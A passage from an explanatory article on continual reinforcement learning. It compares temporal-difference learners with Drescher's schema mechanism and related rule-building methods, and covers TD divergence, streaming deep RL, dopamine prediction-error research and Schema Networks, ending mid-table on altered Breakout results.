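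Lecture slides from McGill University, *More on Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, show this on a grid of 25 squares with a goal in each corner. The rewards at the goals changed every 50 episodes. After each change, ordinary TD learning started with large errors because its predictions still fitted the previous rewards, and as it corrected those errors it lost what it had learned about earlier tasks. Resetting the estimates at each change also did badly because it discarded all progress. A method by Anand and Precup did better on both the current task and the others. It adds two estimates, a permanent one that captures what the tasks have in common and a transient one that adjusts quickly to the current task.

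Most interesting problems have too many states to store each value in a table, so agents compute values from shared parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. An update for one state then changes the estimates for others. This helps when the states are alike, but it can give the agent badly wrong values for unfamiliar inputs, which later updates then use as targets.

A tiny example shows how bad this can get. Let the agent estimate the value of one state as *w* and the value of the next as 2*w*, where *w* is its only parameter. There are no rewards anywhere, so the right answer is *w* = 0. Start at *w* = 1 with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The move from the first state to the second gives

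δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2*w* − *w* = 0.8*w*

The error is positive, so the agent raises *w* by 0.08*w*. But this raises the second state's estimate twice as much as the first's, so the target moves further away. If the agent keeps learning from this one transition, *w* reaches about 47 after 50 updates and never stops growing.

*w* would not keep growing if the agent also learned from what came next. Suppose the second state leads straight to the end of the episode with no reward, so the error there is −2*w*. Each unit of *w* changes that state's estimate by 2, so the update lowers *w* by 0.1 × 2 × 2*w* = 0.4*w*. A full pass through both states multiplies *w* by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so *w* shrinks towards zero with repeated passes.

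Off-policy data come from a policy other than the one the agent is evaluating, such as logs from an earlier version of the agent. They can contain too many transitions of one sort and too few of the sort that would correct the resulting errors. This imbalance can make the value estimates diverge when the agent also uses bootstrapping and function approximation, which computes values from shared parameters.

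In 1995, Leemon Baird published the standard example of TD learning failing to converge. It has seven states, eight parameters and no rewards. The data cover all seven states equally, while the policy under evaluation always goes to the seventh. TD learning makes the parameters grow without limit, although setting them all to zero would give exactly the right values. The same thing happens when each update averages over all the states, so random noise is not the cause. When estimates are weighted sums of features, as in Baird's example, TD(0) converges under standard conditions if the data come from the agent's own policy.

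An agent with all three ingredients does not necessarily diverge. The deep Q-network (DQN), which made deep reinforcement learning famous by playing Atari video games, has all three and learned many games well. But a deployed agent that learns from old records has no general guarantee against divergence.

### Learning from one experience at a time

DQN stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them. This makes the data more off-policy, but in practice it steadies learning because an odd transition is averaged with many ordinary ones. For a deployed agent, the buffer takes up memory, may hold private data, and fills with experiences that become outdated as the world changes.

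In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) tested learning without a replay buffer. They ran five algorithms that used each transition for one update to a neural network and then discarded the transition. Three were modern methods cut down to a buffer of a single transition, and two were classical methods designed for this setting. On 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, the algorithms' typical scores stayed close to those of random play, even after the researchers chose the best of 30 settings for each task. The modern methods recovered when the researchers restored their large buffers.

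The researchers' remedy, Stream-X, puts inputs and rewards on a common scale, keeps the signals inside the network in a steady range with a technique called layer normalisation, and limits the size of each update. The limit works as follows. Let *u* be the change that the TD error and the eligibility trace call for in one parameter, and let *v* be a slowly fading record of the largest recent *u*:

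v<sub>t</sub> = max(β v<sub>t−1</sub>, |u<sub>t</sub>|)

w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> + α u<sub>t</sub> / (v<sub>t</sub> + ε)

The setting β, which is below 1, controls how slowly the record fades, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since *v* is never smaller than the size of *u*, no parameter can move by more than α in one step. If *u* is usually about 1 and jumps to 100, the parameter moves no further than it would have for an ordinary peak, and the next few ordinary updates shrink to about a hundredth of their usual size. A single outlier therefore does little damage. After a real change, the large errors continue, and each can still move the parameter by close to α, but the agent never learns faster in response to surprise, as a learner guided by the Bayes factor would.

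With one fixed configuration per algorithm, Stream-X often matched methods that use large buffers. In the most relevant test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a floor that switched between grippy and slippery every 2 million steps, for ten periods, and the agent was not told when the floor changed. Each time a floor returned, the streaming agent's average score across 60 runs late in that period matched or beat its score from the previous visit. SAC, a standard method with a buffer of a million transitions, learned the first floor well, but its score collapsed at the first switch and stayed low. Stale data in the buffer may explain the collapse, but not why SAC still did poorly long after the buffer had refilled. Elsayed and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the advantage comes from streaming and how much from the rest of their recipe.

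The method also ran on hardware. A physical robot learned over about ten hours to face a target direction in a busy laboratory where people and other robots moved around, but the test did not include another method for comparison. A microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory learned to play the video game Pong from the screen image, and its share of wins against a scripted opponent rose from about 45 to 97 percent.

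Deployment is closer to the set-up of Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*. They trained simulated robots in the ordinary way, let them run for 500,000 steps under familiar conditions, and then abruptly changed something. The streaming learner had 1.5 million steps to adapt, and the researchers measured its success every 10,000 steps. These are the results for the variant with layer normalisation, averaged over five runs:

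| Task and change | Frozen policy | Streaming, best moment | Streaming, average | Batch learner, best moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, one leg stuck | 0% | 86% | 54% | 49% |
| Walking, goals moved | 0% | 85% | 44% | 9% |
| Walking, slippery floor | 0% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Pushing a cube, goal moved | 0% | 78% | 23% | not tested |
| Carrying a box, joints impaired | 8% | 25% | 12% | not tested |

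Streaming clearly beat both freezing the policy and learning in batches when the robot had to walk. But the averages are probably a better guide than the peaks to performance after deployment, since a robot in use can't stop at its best moment. In the cube task, every streaming variant recovered and then fell to a success rate of about 20 percent. The slippery-floor results are also hard to interpret because the friction coefficient was −1.8, and no real floor has negative friction.

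Tuning is a more practical worry. The settings that worked for walking made learning diverge on the arm and the humanoid before anything had changed, so Vitchutripop and colleagues had to search extensively for new ones. They used earlier optimisers by Elsayed's group, and the newer one may be less sensitive to its settings. But an agent that meets an unforeseen change after deployment has no chance to search for new settings. The study also did not measure whether the robots could still do the original task afterwards.

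*Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) aims to learn more from each experience before discarding it. It also trains the network to predict its own later internal representations, which improved performance over learning from value errors alone. In effect, this restores some of the information about events that the TD error leaves out.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known evidence that brains learn in a similar way comes from dopamine, a chemical some neurons use to send signals. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys was much like a TD error. These neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, did not react to a fully predicted one, and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

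*Learning to predict* describes later experiments that tested the match more closely. During blocking, dopamine neurons hardly responded to the reward that followed the old and new cues together, as expected if the error was zero. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated these neurons at that stage, the animals did learn about the new cue, which is good evidence that the signal causes learning. Amo and colleagues found that the dopamine response gradually moved back in time from the reward to the cue during training, as the errors did in the chain of A and B.

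But dopamine seems to carry more than value. Dudhabhate and Costa list findings that the simple theory can't explain. For example, dopamine responds when one reward replaces another of similar worth (the apple and the pear), and it plays a role in learning without any reward. Some researchers conclude that dopamine also carries a world model's errors.

A more radical challenge came in 2022 from Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues. In their model, ANCCR, animals mainly learn backwards: when a reward arrives, they update their estimate of how often the cue came before it. They then work out the forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

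P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment on 30 mice. An odour predicted water 75 percent of the time. The researchers then gave one group extra water without warning between these trials, and both licking and the dopamine response to the odour fell. Another group got the same extra water, but a different odour came before it. These mice licked as much as before, and their dopamine response fell by less. The backward association was equally strong in both groups, so it can't account for the difference.

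TD learning can explain this, because the error at the odour is the discounted value after it minus the value before it. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, so the odour increases value by less. However, this explanation works only if the model represents the waiting period suitably. The traditional TD representation produced no difference, and Qian and colleagues got their best fit from a representation they had designed for the task. To address the objection that they had designed it by hand, they trained small neural networks on TD errors alone, and these developed similar representations.

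*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) responded with new experiments on unlearning. Mice learned that two tones each led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard the first tone without any reward until they stopped responding to it. When the reward came back, they relearned within a few trials. A second group had the same unrewarded trials mixed with rewarded trials of the other tone. These mice relearned as slowly as they had learned at first, and 40 percent never relearned. ANCCR predicts this, because the backward association changes only when a reward arrives without the tone before it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at those rewards, the old memory survived.

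The neural-network model that Qian and colleagues used failed to reproduce the difference between the two groups. One older model based on reward prediction errors reproduced it by assuming that animals infer hidden contexts, but failed on the dopamine experiment. Jeong and colleagues then tested another group of mice, playing the unrewarded tone first and, in later sessions, only the other tone, with rewards. Relearning was slow again, although the mice had stopped responding to the first tone more than two days before those rewards began. This is hard to explain with hidden-context models. Neither side has yet accounted for all of the other's results.

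TD learning works as an engineering method whichever side is right about mice. But the fast relearning in the first group points to a limitation of the simple algorithm. Once V(A) and V(B) have fallen to zero, the TD table is the same as if the reward had never existed, so if the reward returns, the agent has to relearn both values from scratch.

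## The schema mechanism and other methods that build rules from failed predictions

Schema learners store knowledge as explicit statements of what an action does in a given situation. When a statement proves unreliable, they add a more precise one and keep the original, whereas a temporal-difference learner overwrites its old knowledge. The best-known schema learner is the schema mechanism, which Gary Drescher developed at MIT in the 1980s.

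### Piaget's schemas

The idea comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied his own three children during their first few years. Drescher (1980) explains in *Suggestions for Genetic A. I* that a schema, in Piaget's theory, is a unit of behaviour and knowledge, such as grasping an object that one sees. Babies apply a schema to whatever they meet, so a baby who sucks a nipple will also suck a finger or a toy. Piaget called this assimilation. Babies also adjust their schemas when they meet something new, which he called accommodation. For example, a baby at first searches haphazardly for the nipple, but after many attempts it turns left when it feels the nipple on its left cheek.

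Piaget described what these processes achieve but not how they work, and Drescher wanted to write a program that did the same job. He could check the program's progress against Piaget's record of infant development. Infants learn slowly and make strange mistakes, so without such a record it would be hard to tell a normally developing program from a broken one.

The 1980 paper was only a proposal. *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (Drescher, 1987) reported a partial implementation. Drescher's doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), reported a much fuller one and became a book in 1991. Robert Ramstad, a student at MIT, then rewrote most of the program from these descriptions to see whether it would produce the same results. The explanation below mostly follows his *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1993).

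### A small simulated world

The program controls a simulated robot with roughly the abilities of a baby who can't yet move around. The robot has a body, one hand and an eye, and its world is a flat grid of 7 by 7 squares. Its ten actions are moving its hand one square in any of four directions, shifting its gaze in the same four directions, grasping, and letting go. The robot sees an area of 5 by 5 squares, with fine detail only in the middle. The grid contains two objects, one of them within reach. Every 200 steps or so, the objects move to a new place.

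The robot's sensory input consists of 141 items, each either on or off. One item is on when the hand is closed, another when the hand is holding something, and another when an object touches the fingers. These descriptions are only for human readers. The program starts with no information about what an item means or which actions affect it.

### How the mechanism builds a schema

A schema has a context, an action and a result, which researchers write with slashes between them:

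object at the fingers / grasp / holding something

The context and the result are each a list of items that must be on or off, and either list can be empty. The schema is a prediction that if the context holds and the robot takes the action, the result will follow. It is not an instruction to take the action, and it predicts nothing about other contexts. Each schema has a reliability, which is how often the result has followed when the robot took the action in that context, with recent trials counting for more.

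There are far too many possible schemas to test. A context can require an item to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so 141 items allow 3<sup>141</sup> contexts for each action, or about 10<sup>67</sup>. Drescher's solution, marginal attribution, adds one item at a time to a schema.

The program begins with ten bare schemas, one per action, which have no context or result. For each action, it compares how often an item turns on after that action with how often it turns on after other actions, and does the same for items turning off. If the action makes enough of a difference, the program creates a new schema with that item as its result. Drescher called this a result spinoff.

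The hand closes only when the robot grasps, and the first schema that Drescher's program built was

/ grasp / hand closed

Grasping often fails to catch an object, because there may be nothing at the fingers. But the robot starts holding something much more often after grasping than after any other action, so the program also creates

/ grasp / holding something

This schema is unreliable, so the program looks for the conditions under which it works. For every item, it compares how often the schema succeeds when the item is on and when it is off. Grasping succeeds far more often when an object touches the fingers, so the program creates a new schema with "object at the fingers" as its context, which is the schema described at the start of this explanation. A schema created this way is called a context spinoff, and it can have spinoffs of its own, with longer contexts.

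A program that kept only reliable rules would have discarded "/ grasp / holding something" and might never have found the better version. Marginal attribution keeps that rule because grasping makes holding something more likely, even if it still rarely happens.

In Ramstad's program, each comparison is a counter that runs from −15 to 15. Evidence that agrees with the counter's current direction moves it 2 points farther from zero, and contrary evidence moves it 3 points back. The program alternates between trials with the item on and trials with it off, so that a long run of one kind can't distort the result. A context spinoff happens when the counter reaches either end. For the grasping example, this takes at least 15 trials, in which eight successful grasps with an object at the fingers alternate with seven failed grasps without one.

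Once a context spinoff exists, the parent schema resets its counters and ignores any trial that the spinoff covers. The program can then search the unexplained cases for other conditions. When several items qualify, it chooses the one that is on least often, which helps it avoid long contexts when one specific item is enough.

### Where surprise enters

When an item turns on or off, the schema mechanism treats the change as explained if a reliable schema predicted it and as unexplained otherwise. It has no numerical measure of surprise.

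When the program compares one action with the others, schemas whose action the robot did not take learn only from surprises. If an item turns on after the robot moves its hand left, that counts as evidence that moving left turns it on, whether or not a schema predicted the change. If the item turns on after some other action, that counts against moving left only if no schema predicted the change.

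Suppose the program is learning how the hand gets to the centre of its range. The hand can arrive from four sides, so at first every arrival from another side counts against the idea that moving left brings it there. Once the program has reliable schemas for the other three moves, it can explain those arrivals and stops counting them against moving left, whose effect becomes clearer. This is a little like blocking, except that the prediction stops an action from losing credit.

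Failed predictions also lower a schema's reliability, and they help to show which condition is missing from its context. The simulated hand opens by itself after three steps. If it is already closed when the robot grasps, it sometimes opens straight afterwards, and "/ grasp / hand closed" fails. In 9 of 20 runs, Ramstad's program found the missing condition:

hand not closed / grasp / hand closed

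So a robot whose goal is a closed hand should open it first, which is a fairly subtle thing to learn from an occasional failure.

However, no single failure produces a new schema. One observation moves a counter by at most 3 points, so an outlier does little harm, but the program also needs many trials to learn a real regularity. For example, it was slow to learn that shifting its gaze has no effect when the eye has already turned as far as it can. To learn this, the robot must repeat the same useless movement with an object in the same part of its view, and in 3 of the 20 runs the program built no schemas about it.

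Drescher originally contrasted his proposal, in which schemas test hypotheses, with programs that passively tabulate associations, but the finished mechanism does a great deal of tabulating. Surprise seems better described as determining which evidence counts than as triggering the learning.

### Inventing a variable for a hidden condition

Some schemas stay unreliable whatever the program adds to their context, because success depends on something that no item records. For example, when the robot looks towards a certain square, it sees an object only if the object is there, which may be a quarter of the time. The robot cannot sense where the object is while it is looking elsewhere.

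But the object usually stays in one place for a while, so if the robot recently looked there and saw it, looking again will probably work. The program therefore also records each schema's local consistency, which is how often the schema succeeds when its previous attempt succeeded. If a schema is unreliable overall but has high local consistency, the program creates a new variable, called a synthetic item. When this item is on, it means the schema would succeed if the robot tried it now. In this example, it means roughly that the object is in that square, whether or not the robot is looking.

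The program has to work out the state of a synthetic item for itself:

- If the robot tries the schema, success turns the item on and failure turns it off.
- If a more specific and reliable version of the schema applies, the item turns on without a test.
- If another reliable schema predicts a change in the item, the program assumes that the change happened.
- If there is no new evidence, the item keeps its state for as long as that state usually lasts, and then becomes unknown.

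Direct tests take priority over the other kinds of evidence. When the indirect evidence conflicts, the item becomes unknown.

The gripper robot whose camera can't tell wet objects from dry ones could benefit from such an item. Suppose it can hold only dry objects, and that wet and dry objects arrive in alternating batches of 40 on average. Its grip would succeed half the time overall, but 97.5 percent of the time straight after a success, because only the last object in each dry batch is followed by a wet one. That pattern would give the program reason to invent an item for "the grip works at the moment". If wet and dry objects arrived in random order, a success would not help predict the next attempt, so the program would have no reason to invent the item. The item would represent whatever makes the grip work, not water as such.

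Synthetic items could also help a learner when earlier conditions return. As soon as one grip succeeds, the item turns on, and every schema with that item in its context applies again, without the relearning that a temporal-difference learner would need. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the mice that relearned a reward within a few trials may have been doing something similar, although hidden conditions of this kind did not easily explain the study's other results.

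### What Drescher's program learned, and what Ramstad reproduced

Drescher's program built schemas for grasping, moving the hand from one square to the next, and bringing an object into the detailed part of the robot's view. It then added goal-directed actions, in which reaching a certain state, such as having the hand in the middle of the view, counts as a single action. To carry one out, the program chains together reliable schemas that lead from the present state to the goal.

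With these actions, the program learned how to touch an object it could see and how to look at an object it could feel. It also invented synthetic items for "there is something to touch at this position" and "there is something to see at this position", and built schemas that connected them. If the robot had felt an object somewhere, the program could predict that looking there would bring it into view. This is an early form of the idea that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them, which Piaget's youngest infants seemed to lack. When an object moved out of sight, the infants watching it often lost interest or looked back to where they had first seen it.

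The thesis and the book each reported results from a single run of the program. Ramstad wanted to know whether those results came from the published ideas or from some undocumented detail of the code, so he ran his own version 20 times with different random numbers. Only two runs reached the planned 10,000 steps. The other 18 ran out of space first under his limits of 3,600 schemas and 200 combinations of items.

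He sorted Drescher's results into 22 categories. His version could test 12 of them, and it supported 11. The program learned that grasping closes the hand in all 20 runs, and that an object at the fingers makes grasping work in 18. The averages for some other categories were as follows:

| What the schemas describe | Schemas per run | Reliable schemas per run |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping and letting go | 6.7 | 5.6 |
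| How moving the hand changes its position | 37.5 | 32.6 |
| How moving the hand brings it to the body | 14.7 | 13.7 |
| How shifting the gaze moves an object in the coarse view | 41.3 | 38.1 |
| How shifting the gaze moves an object in the detailed view | 209.2 | 143.7 |
| When shifting the gaze has no effect | 5.5 | 4.0 |

The detailed view produced many unreliable schemas because different objects share some of their visual details. The program had to learn which details belonged together, often by building a poor schema first and a better one later. The one category that failed seems to have done so mostly because of how it was defined. The thesis defines it more strictly than the book does, and Ramstad's runs produced schemas that fit the book's definition but none that fit the thesis's.

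The other ten categories depended on goal-directed actions, which Ramstad left unfinished, partly because they took too much memory. His program created synthetic items, but he excluded every schema that contained one from his analysis, because the examples in Drescher's results also relied on goal-directed actions. The replication is therefore good evidence for marginal attribution, but only Drescher's own runs support the most striking result, the beginnings of a concept of objects.

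Drescher's and Ramstad's experiments don't show whether the schemas help a robot achieve anything. Drescher's program spent some of its time pursuing states it valued, but neither his thesis nor his book measured how well it reached them. Ramstad removed values and goals and had the program choose each action at random. The objects moved from time to time, but the rules of the world stayed the same throughout each run, so these experiments didn't test the kind of distribution shift that later learners such as Schema Networks faced.

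### The cost of keeping every schema

The program never deletes a schema. This protects old knowledge, and an unreliable parent can still be useful, because it covers cases that its spinoffs don't and goes on gathering evidence for new ones. But the cost keeps rising. *Goal-independent Learning*, a chapter of a 1994 MIT thesis by Leonard Foner, explains why. At every step, the basic program goes through every item for every schema, once to update its statistics and once to look for possible spinoffs:

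work per step = 2 × (number of items) × (number of schemas)

With 141 items and 3,600 schemas, the schema mechanism performs about a million operations for each action the robot takes. A camera with twice as many pixels would roughly double the visual part of the work, even if the extra pixels never changed. A run took Drescher about a day on a parallel computer with more than 4,000 processors. Ramstad's simplified version took more than two days on an ordinary workstation.

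Foner (1994), in *Paying Attention to What's Important*, proposed that the program attend to fewer items and schemas. His focused version updates statistics only for items that changed in the last two steps and, apart from the bare schemas, only in schemas that mention a changed item. When it looks for spinoffs, it considers only items that changed in the last step and schemas whose statistics have just changed. If 10 items had changed and 200 schemas were relevant, each pass would take 2,000 operations instead of about 500,000.

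Foner found that this greatly reduced the computation without making the learned knowledge worse, and that the program needed only slightly more experience to learn the same things. He tested the knowledge by checking whether the program could chain its reliable schemas into a plan from the present state to a goal, which is a more practical test than counting schemas. Because even random actions often reach a goal in such a small world, he also looked at how short the plans were.

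The savings depend on the kind of world. A memory of two steps works when effects follow their causes almost at once. Foner found that memories of up to 100 steps added very little in this world, but a robot whose actions had delayed effects would need more than two. The program also ignores items next to the ones that changed, which suits a world where every object fills exactly one square.

Foner's program may also miss some failed predictions, because it selects items that have changed and a prediction can fail when nothing changes. If the robot grasps and its hand stays empty, the item for holding something doesn't change, so the program may not update the schema that predicted success. Foner saw a version of this problem when he shortened the memory to less than two steps and the program had trouble registering that an action had left an item unchanged.

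### Rewriting a rule after one failure

Nadeesha Ranasinghe and Wei-Min Shen, at the University of Southern California, developed a method called surprise-based learning, and in 2008 they described tests of it on a physical robot. The method's rules resemble schemas, with conditions, an action and a prediction, but it reacts much faster than the schema mechanism because it changes a rule as soon as the rule fails.

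The robot had a camera and a short-range distance sensor, and it moved inside a large box with a white floor and four walls of different colours. It had no information about what its actions did. When it tried an action for which it had no rule, it looked for the most noticeable change and made that the prediction. After moving forward while facing the red wall, it created this rule:

red wall in view / forward / red wall looks larger

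Near the wall, the camera could no longer see the floor. When the robot tried to move forward again, the wall stayed the same size, which was a surprise. The program then compared the scene before this failure with the scene before the rule's last success. The floor had been in view before the success but not before the failure, so the program split the rule in two. Leaving out an extra prediction about the floor, the new rules were:

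red wall and floor in view / forward / red wall looks larger

red wall but no floor in view / forward / red wall does not look larger

If one rule of such a pair fails later, the program refines both. Suppose a rule has the conditions A and B, its partner has A and not B, and the comparison finds a further difference C. The first rule then requires A, B and C, and its partner requires A and "not both B and C", so together they still cover every case where A holds. Each rule keeps its prediction. Unlike the schema mechanism, this method rewrites its old rules, which limits the number of rules.

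To test whether the rules were useful, Ranasinghe and Shen gave the robot a goal, such as a view of a particular corner, and had it plan a way there. In the best set-up, which had six possible actions, including small and large turns, the robot reached the goal in five of six experiments, after an average of 85 actions and 37 surprises. With only four actions, it succeeded in three of six, because a large turn could carry the robot past the view that would have shown how two walls were connected.

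The robot also did better when it repeated a new action a few times, which tested the new rule immediately. In a simpler version of the four-action set-up, it reached the goal in two of six experiments with this bias towards repetition and in one of six when it chose actions entirely at random. These numbers are too small to measure the effect precisely. But two people who steered the robot without knowing how the program worked also repeated actions, which suggests that repetition is a natural way to test a prediction.

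A bigger problem is that the method assumes the robot's sensors can reveal the cause of any important change. It doesn't use probabilities, and Ranasinghe and Shen's remedy for ambiguity was to add more sensors or more kinds of comparison. When they removed the distance sensor, the robot could no longer predict what would happen when it backed away from a wall, and it failed to reach the goal in each of the three experiments. The robot did cope with shadows that made the camera misidentify colours, but only if the camera made the same mistake every time.

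Splitting a rule after one failure would be risky in a noisier setting, because the program treats every surprise as evidence of a lasting regularity. If the wheels slipped once for no lasting reason, it would still look for a difference between the two scenes and could add an irrelevant condition to a good rule. The schema mechanism instead waits for many trials, so it responds much more slowly.

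### Inferring an event that nobody saw

Matthew Molineaux and David Aha designed an agent that explains a surprise by working out what happened since it last observed the world. The agent starts with a model of its own actions and of some events that can happen without it. When an observation contradicts its expectations, it first looks for a sequence of known events that would explain the observation. If it can't find one, it assumes that an unknown kind of event took place and learns a model of when such events occur and what they do, so that it can plan around them. In simulations, the agent's plans were more efficient to carry out when it learned these models.

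These methods would respond differently when an object slips from the gripper robot. Surprise-based learning would search the robot's observations for a condition to add to its rule, but would find nothing useful because wet and dry objects look the same. The schema mechanism might eventually invent an item representing whether the grip currently works. An agent like Molineaux and Aha's could suppose that something had happened to the object before it arrived. If slips tended to follow a visible event, such as a sprinkler test, the agent could learn to expect them before trying to grip.

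## Schema learners and temporal-difference learners in a changed world

The gripper robot from the first section shows how the two kinds of learner respond to the same failure. Suppose the robot now has two sensors, one that is on when an object touches its fingers and one that is on when the object is wet. In training, every object was dry and every grip on contact succeeded. After deployment, half the objects are wet, and wet objects always slip.

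### One slip, two responses

The temporal-difference (TD) learner in this example estimates the value of a grip as a weighted sum:

estimate = *c* × contact + *w* × wet

Contact and wet are each 1 or 0, and after training *c* = 1 and *w* = 0. The reward is 1 if the grip holds and 0 if it slips, and the attempt then ends. There is no next state, so the TD error is the reward minus the estimate. The step size is 0.1.

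For the first wet object, the estimate is 1 and the reward is 0, so the error is −1. Both sensors are on, so the update lowers both weights by 0.1, to *c* = 0.9 and *w* = −0.1. The estimate for wet objects correctly falls to 0.8, but the estimate for dry objects also falls, to 0.9, although nothing about dry objects has changed. When the robot next holds a dry object, the error is 0.1 and *c* rises to 0.91.

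If wet and dry objects keep alternating and the robot tries to grip them all, the estimate for dry objects gets worse before it gets better:

| Objects of each kind so far | Estimate for dry objects | Estimate for wet objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.04 |

If the robot now skips any object whose estimate is below 0.5, it stops gripping wet objects after four slips. But every success with a dry object raises *c*, which raises the estimate for wet objects too, so after three more dry objects the robot tries a wet one again. It stops trying them permanently only after the eighth slip, when *w* has fallen below −0.5.

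This interference comes from the shared weight *c*. A TD learner with a separate value for each combination of sensor readings would leave its estimate for dry objects unchanged, but it would have to learn about every new combination from scratch.

The schema learner starts with the rule

object at the fingers / grasp / holding something

In Ramstad's version, the program needs at least 15 trials, about half of them slips, before it adds a second rule:

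object at the fingers, not wet / grasp / holding something

From then on, slips with wet objects can't affect the record of the new rule. Until then, one rule covers both kinds of object and its reliability drifts towards 0.5, so the schema learner also loses confidence in dry objects for a while. The two learners need a similar number of slips in this example, but the TD learner begins to tell wet from dry after the first one.

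### When no sensor detects the cause

Without the wetness sensor, the TD learner can adjust only *c*. If wet and dry objects arrive in random order, *c* settles near 0.5 and keeps fluctuating by about 0.1. This matches the average outcome but is wrong for every individual object. The schema learner's rule does no better, with a reliability of about 0.5.

If the objects come in batches of 40, *c* falls towards 0 during a wet batch and climbs back towards 1 during a dry one, but it is on the wrong side of 0.5 for about the first seven objects of each batch. A schema learner that has invented a synthetic item for whether the grip works is wrong for only one object per batch, because a single slip or success switches the item.

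That speed also makes the schema learner overreact to chance failures. If a single dry object slips for no lasting reason, the item turns off and the next prediction is wrong too, whereas *c* only falls from about 1 to 0.9. An engineer could give the TD learner much the same advantage by adding a feature that records whether the last grip succeeded. The schema learner's main strength here is that it can build such a variable without help.

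### The comparison point by point

The table compares a simple TD learner with the schema mechanism as Drescher and Ramstad built it.

| | Simple TD learner | Schema mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Reward and later value differ from the estimate | A rule's result does not follow, or an item changes without a reliable rule that predicted it |
| What changes | Existing numbers | Reliabilities and counters at first, then new rules and items |
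| Speed | A small change after every error | No new rule until many trials have passed |
| Interference | Shared weights spread an error to other inputs | Old rules stay, and each exception gets its own record |
| Hidden causes | Averages over them, or follows them with a delay | Can invent an item if successes come in runs |
| A single odd event | Moves the estimate by a fraction of the error | Barely affects the rules but can flip a synthetic item |
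| Cost per step | Grows with the number of weights | Grows with the number of items times the number of rules |
| Dependence on the designer | Needs features that separate the cases | Needs items that separate the cases |

The last row may matter most in practice. Both learners handled the wet objects well only because someone had installed the right sensor, and a camera does not provide a ready-made signal for "wet". A TD learner can also compare its options directly by their estimated values, while schemas only predict results, so a schema learner also needs goals and a way to plan.

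### Better schemas for hidden causes

Holmes and Isbell (2004), in *Schema Learning*, revised Drescher's mechanism and measured how often its predictions were wrong. Two of their changes concern synthetic items. They dropped the requirement that a schema's successes come in runs, so their program creates an item for any schema that stays unreliable when adding more conditions no longer helps. They also let the program learn which actions turn an item on or off, instead of relying on how long each state usually lasted.

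These changes would help the gripper robot if wet and dry objects strictly alternated. The original mechanism would not create an item, because a success would never follow a success. The revised program could create one and learn that each grip reverses its state.

Holmes and Isbell tested both versions on three small artificial worlds whose sensors did not fully reveal the current state. In the world called flip, every action has a fixed effect, but one action does nothing, which confuses a learner that relies on its last few observations. In float/reset, one of the two actions has partly random effects. The third world is a more predictable version of float/reset. The programs chose actions at random for 10,000 steps, and these are the average shares of wrong predictions over ten runs:

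| Learner | Flip | Float/reset | Modified float/reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised mechanism | 2.0% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| Revised, without synthetic items | 33.1% | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| Original mechanism | 42.6% | 14.0% | 29.9% |
| Original, without synthetic items | 39.9% | 13.9% | 31.5% |

The revised program eventually made no errors in two of the worlds. The original program did slightly worse on flip with synthetic items than without them, because it assumed that a hidden condition would last when it was about to change.

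The researchers also compared the schema learner with predictive state representations, a method that describes the present situation by the probabilities of future observations. On four problems the error rates differed by less than two percentage points, and the schema learner's was usually higher. But the other method needed between 1 and 10 million training steps and access to the true model of the world, while the schema learner needed at most 30,000 steps and only its own observations.

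A further test used recordings of nine Japanese speakers saying two vowels in a row. The program treated the vowels as actions and predicted 12 features of the sound. With up to three conditions per schema, it was wrong 1.2 percent of the time while learning, and 1.6 percent after it had stopped adding schemas. With only two conditions, the figures were 4.6 and 9.0 percent. The baseline, which always predicted that nothing would change, was wrong 30.3 percent of the time. That baseline is weak, and Holmes and Isbell had switched off synthetic items to keep the computation manageable.

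This test did include a kind of distribution shift, because the sound changed whenever a new speaker began. To adapt faster, the program updated each probability with

new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × outcome

where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, and α is the program's current accuracy. At 99 percent accuracy, a new observation has a weight of 0.01. If a new speaker cuts the accuracy to 70 percent, the weight rises to 0.3, so failure speeds up learning.

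But the rule doesn't distinguish a changed world from a noisy one. Nobody can predict a fair coin more than half the time, so α would stay near 0.5 and the estimate would jump halfway to the latest result on every toss. Holmes and Isbell did not report how the program would have done with a fixed α, so it is hard to know how much the rule contributed.

### Schema Networks and altered Atari games

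*Schema Networks* (2017), from the AI company Vicarious, is the best-known comparison of schemas with deep reinforcement learning. It used Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. A Schema Network receives the screen as a list of entities, such as parts of the paddle, each with attributes such as position and type. A schema predicts one attribute or a reward at the next time step from the current attributes of nearby entities and, sometimes, the action. To play, the network searches backwards from a possible reward for actions that would lead to it.

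The opponent was A3C, a deep reinforcement learning method that corrects its value estimates with TD errors. Both learned an ordinary version of the game and then played altered versions without further training. These are the average scores:

| Altered version | Schema Network | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle | 35.2 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
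| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 21.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −0.1 | −39.4 | −17.5 |

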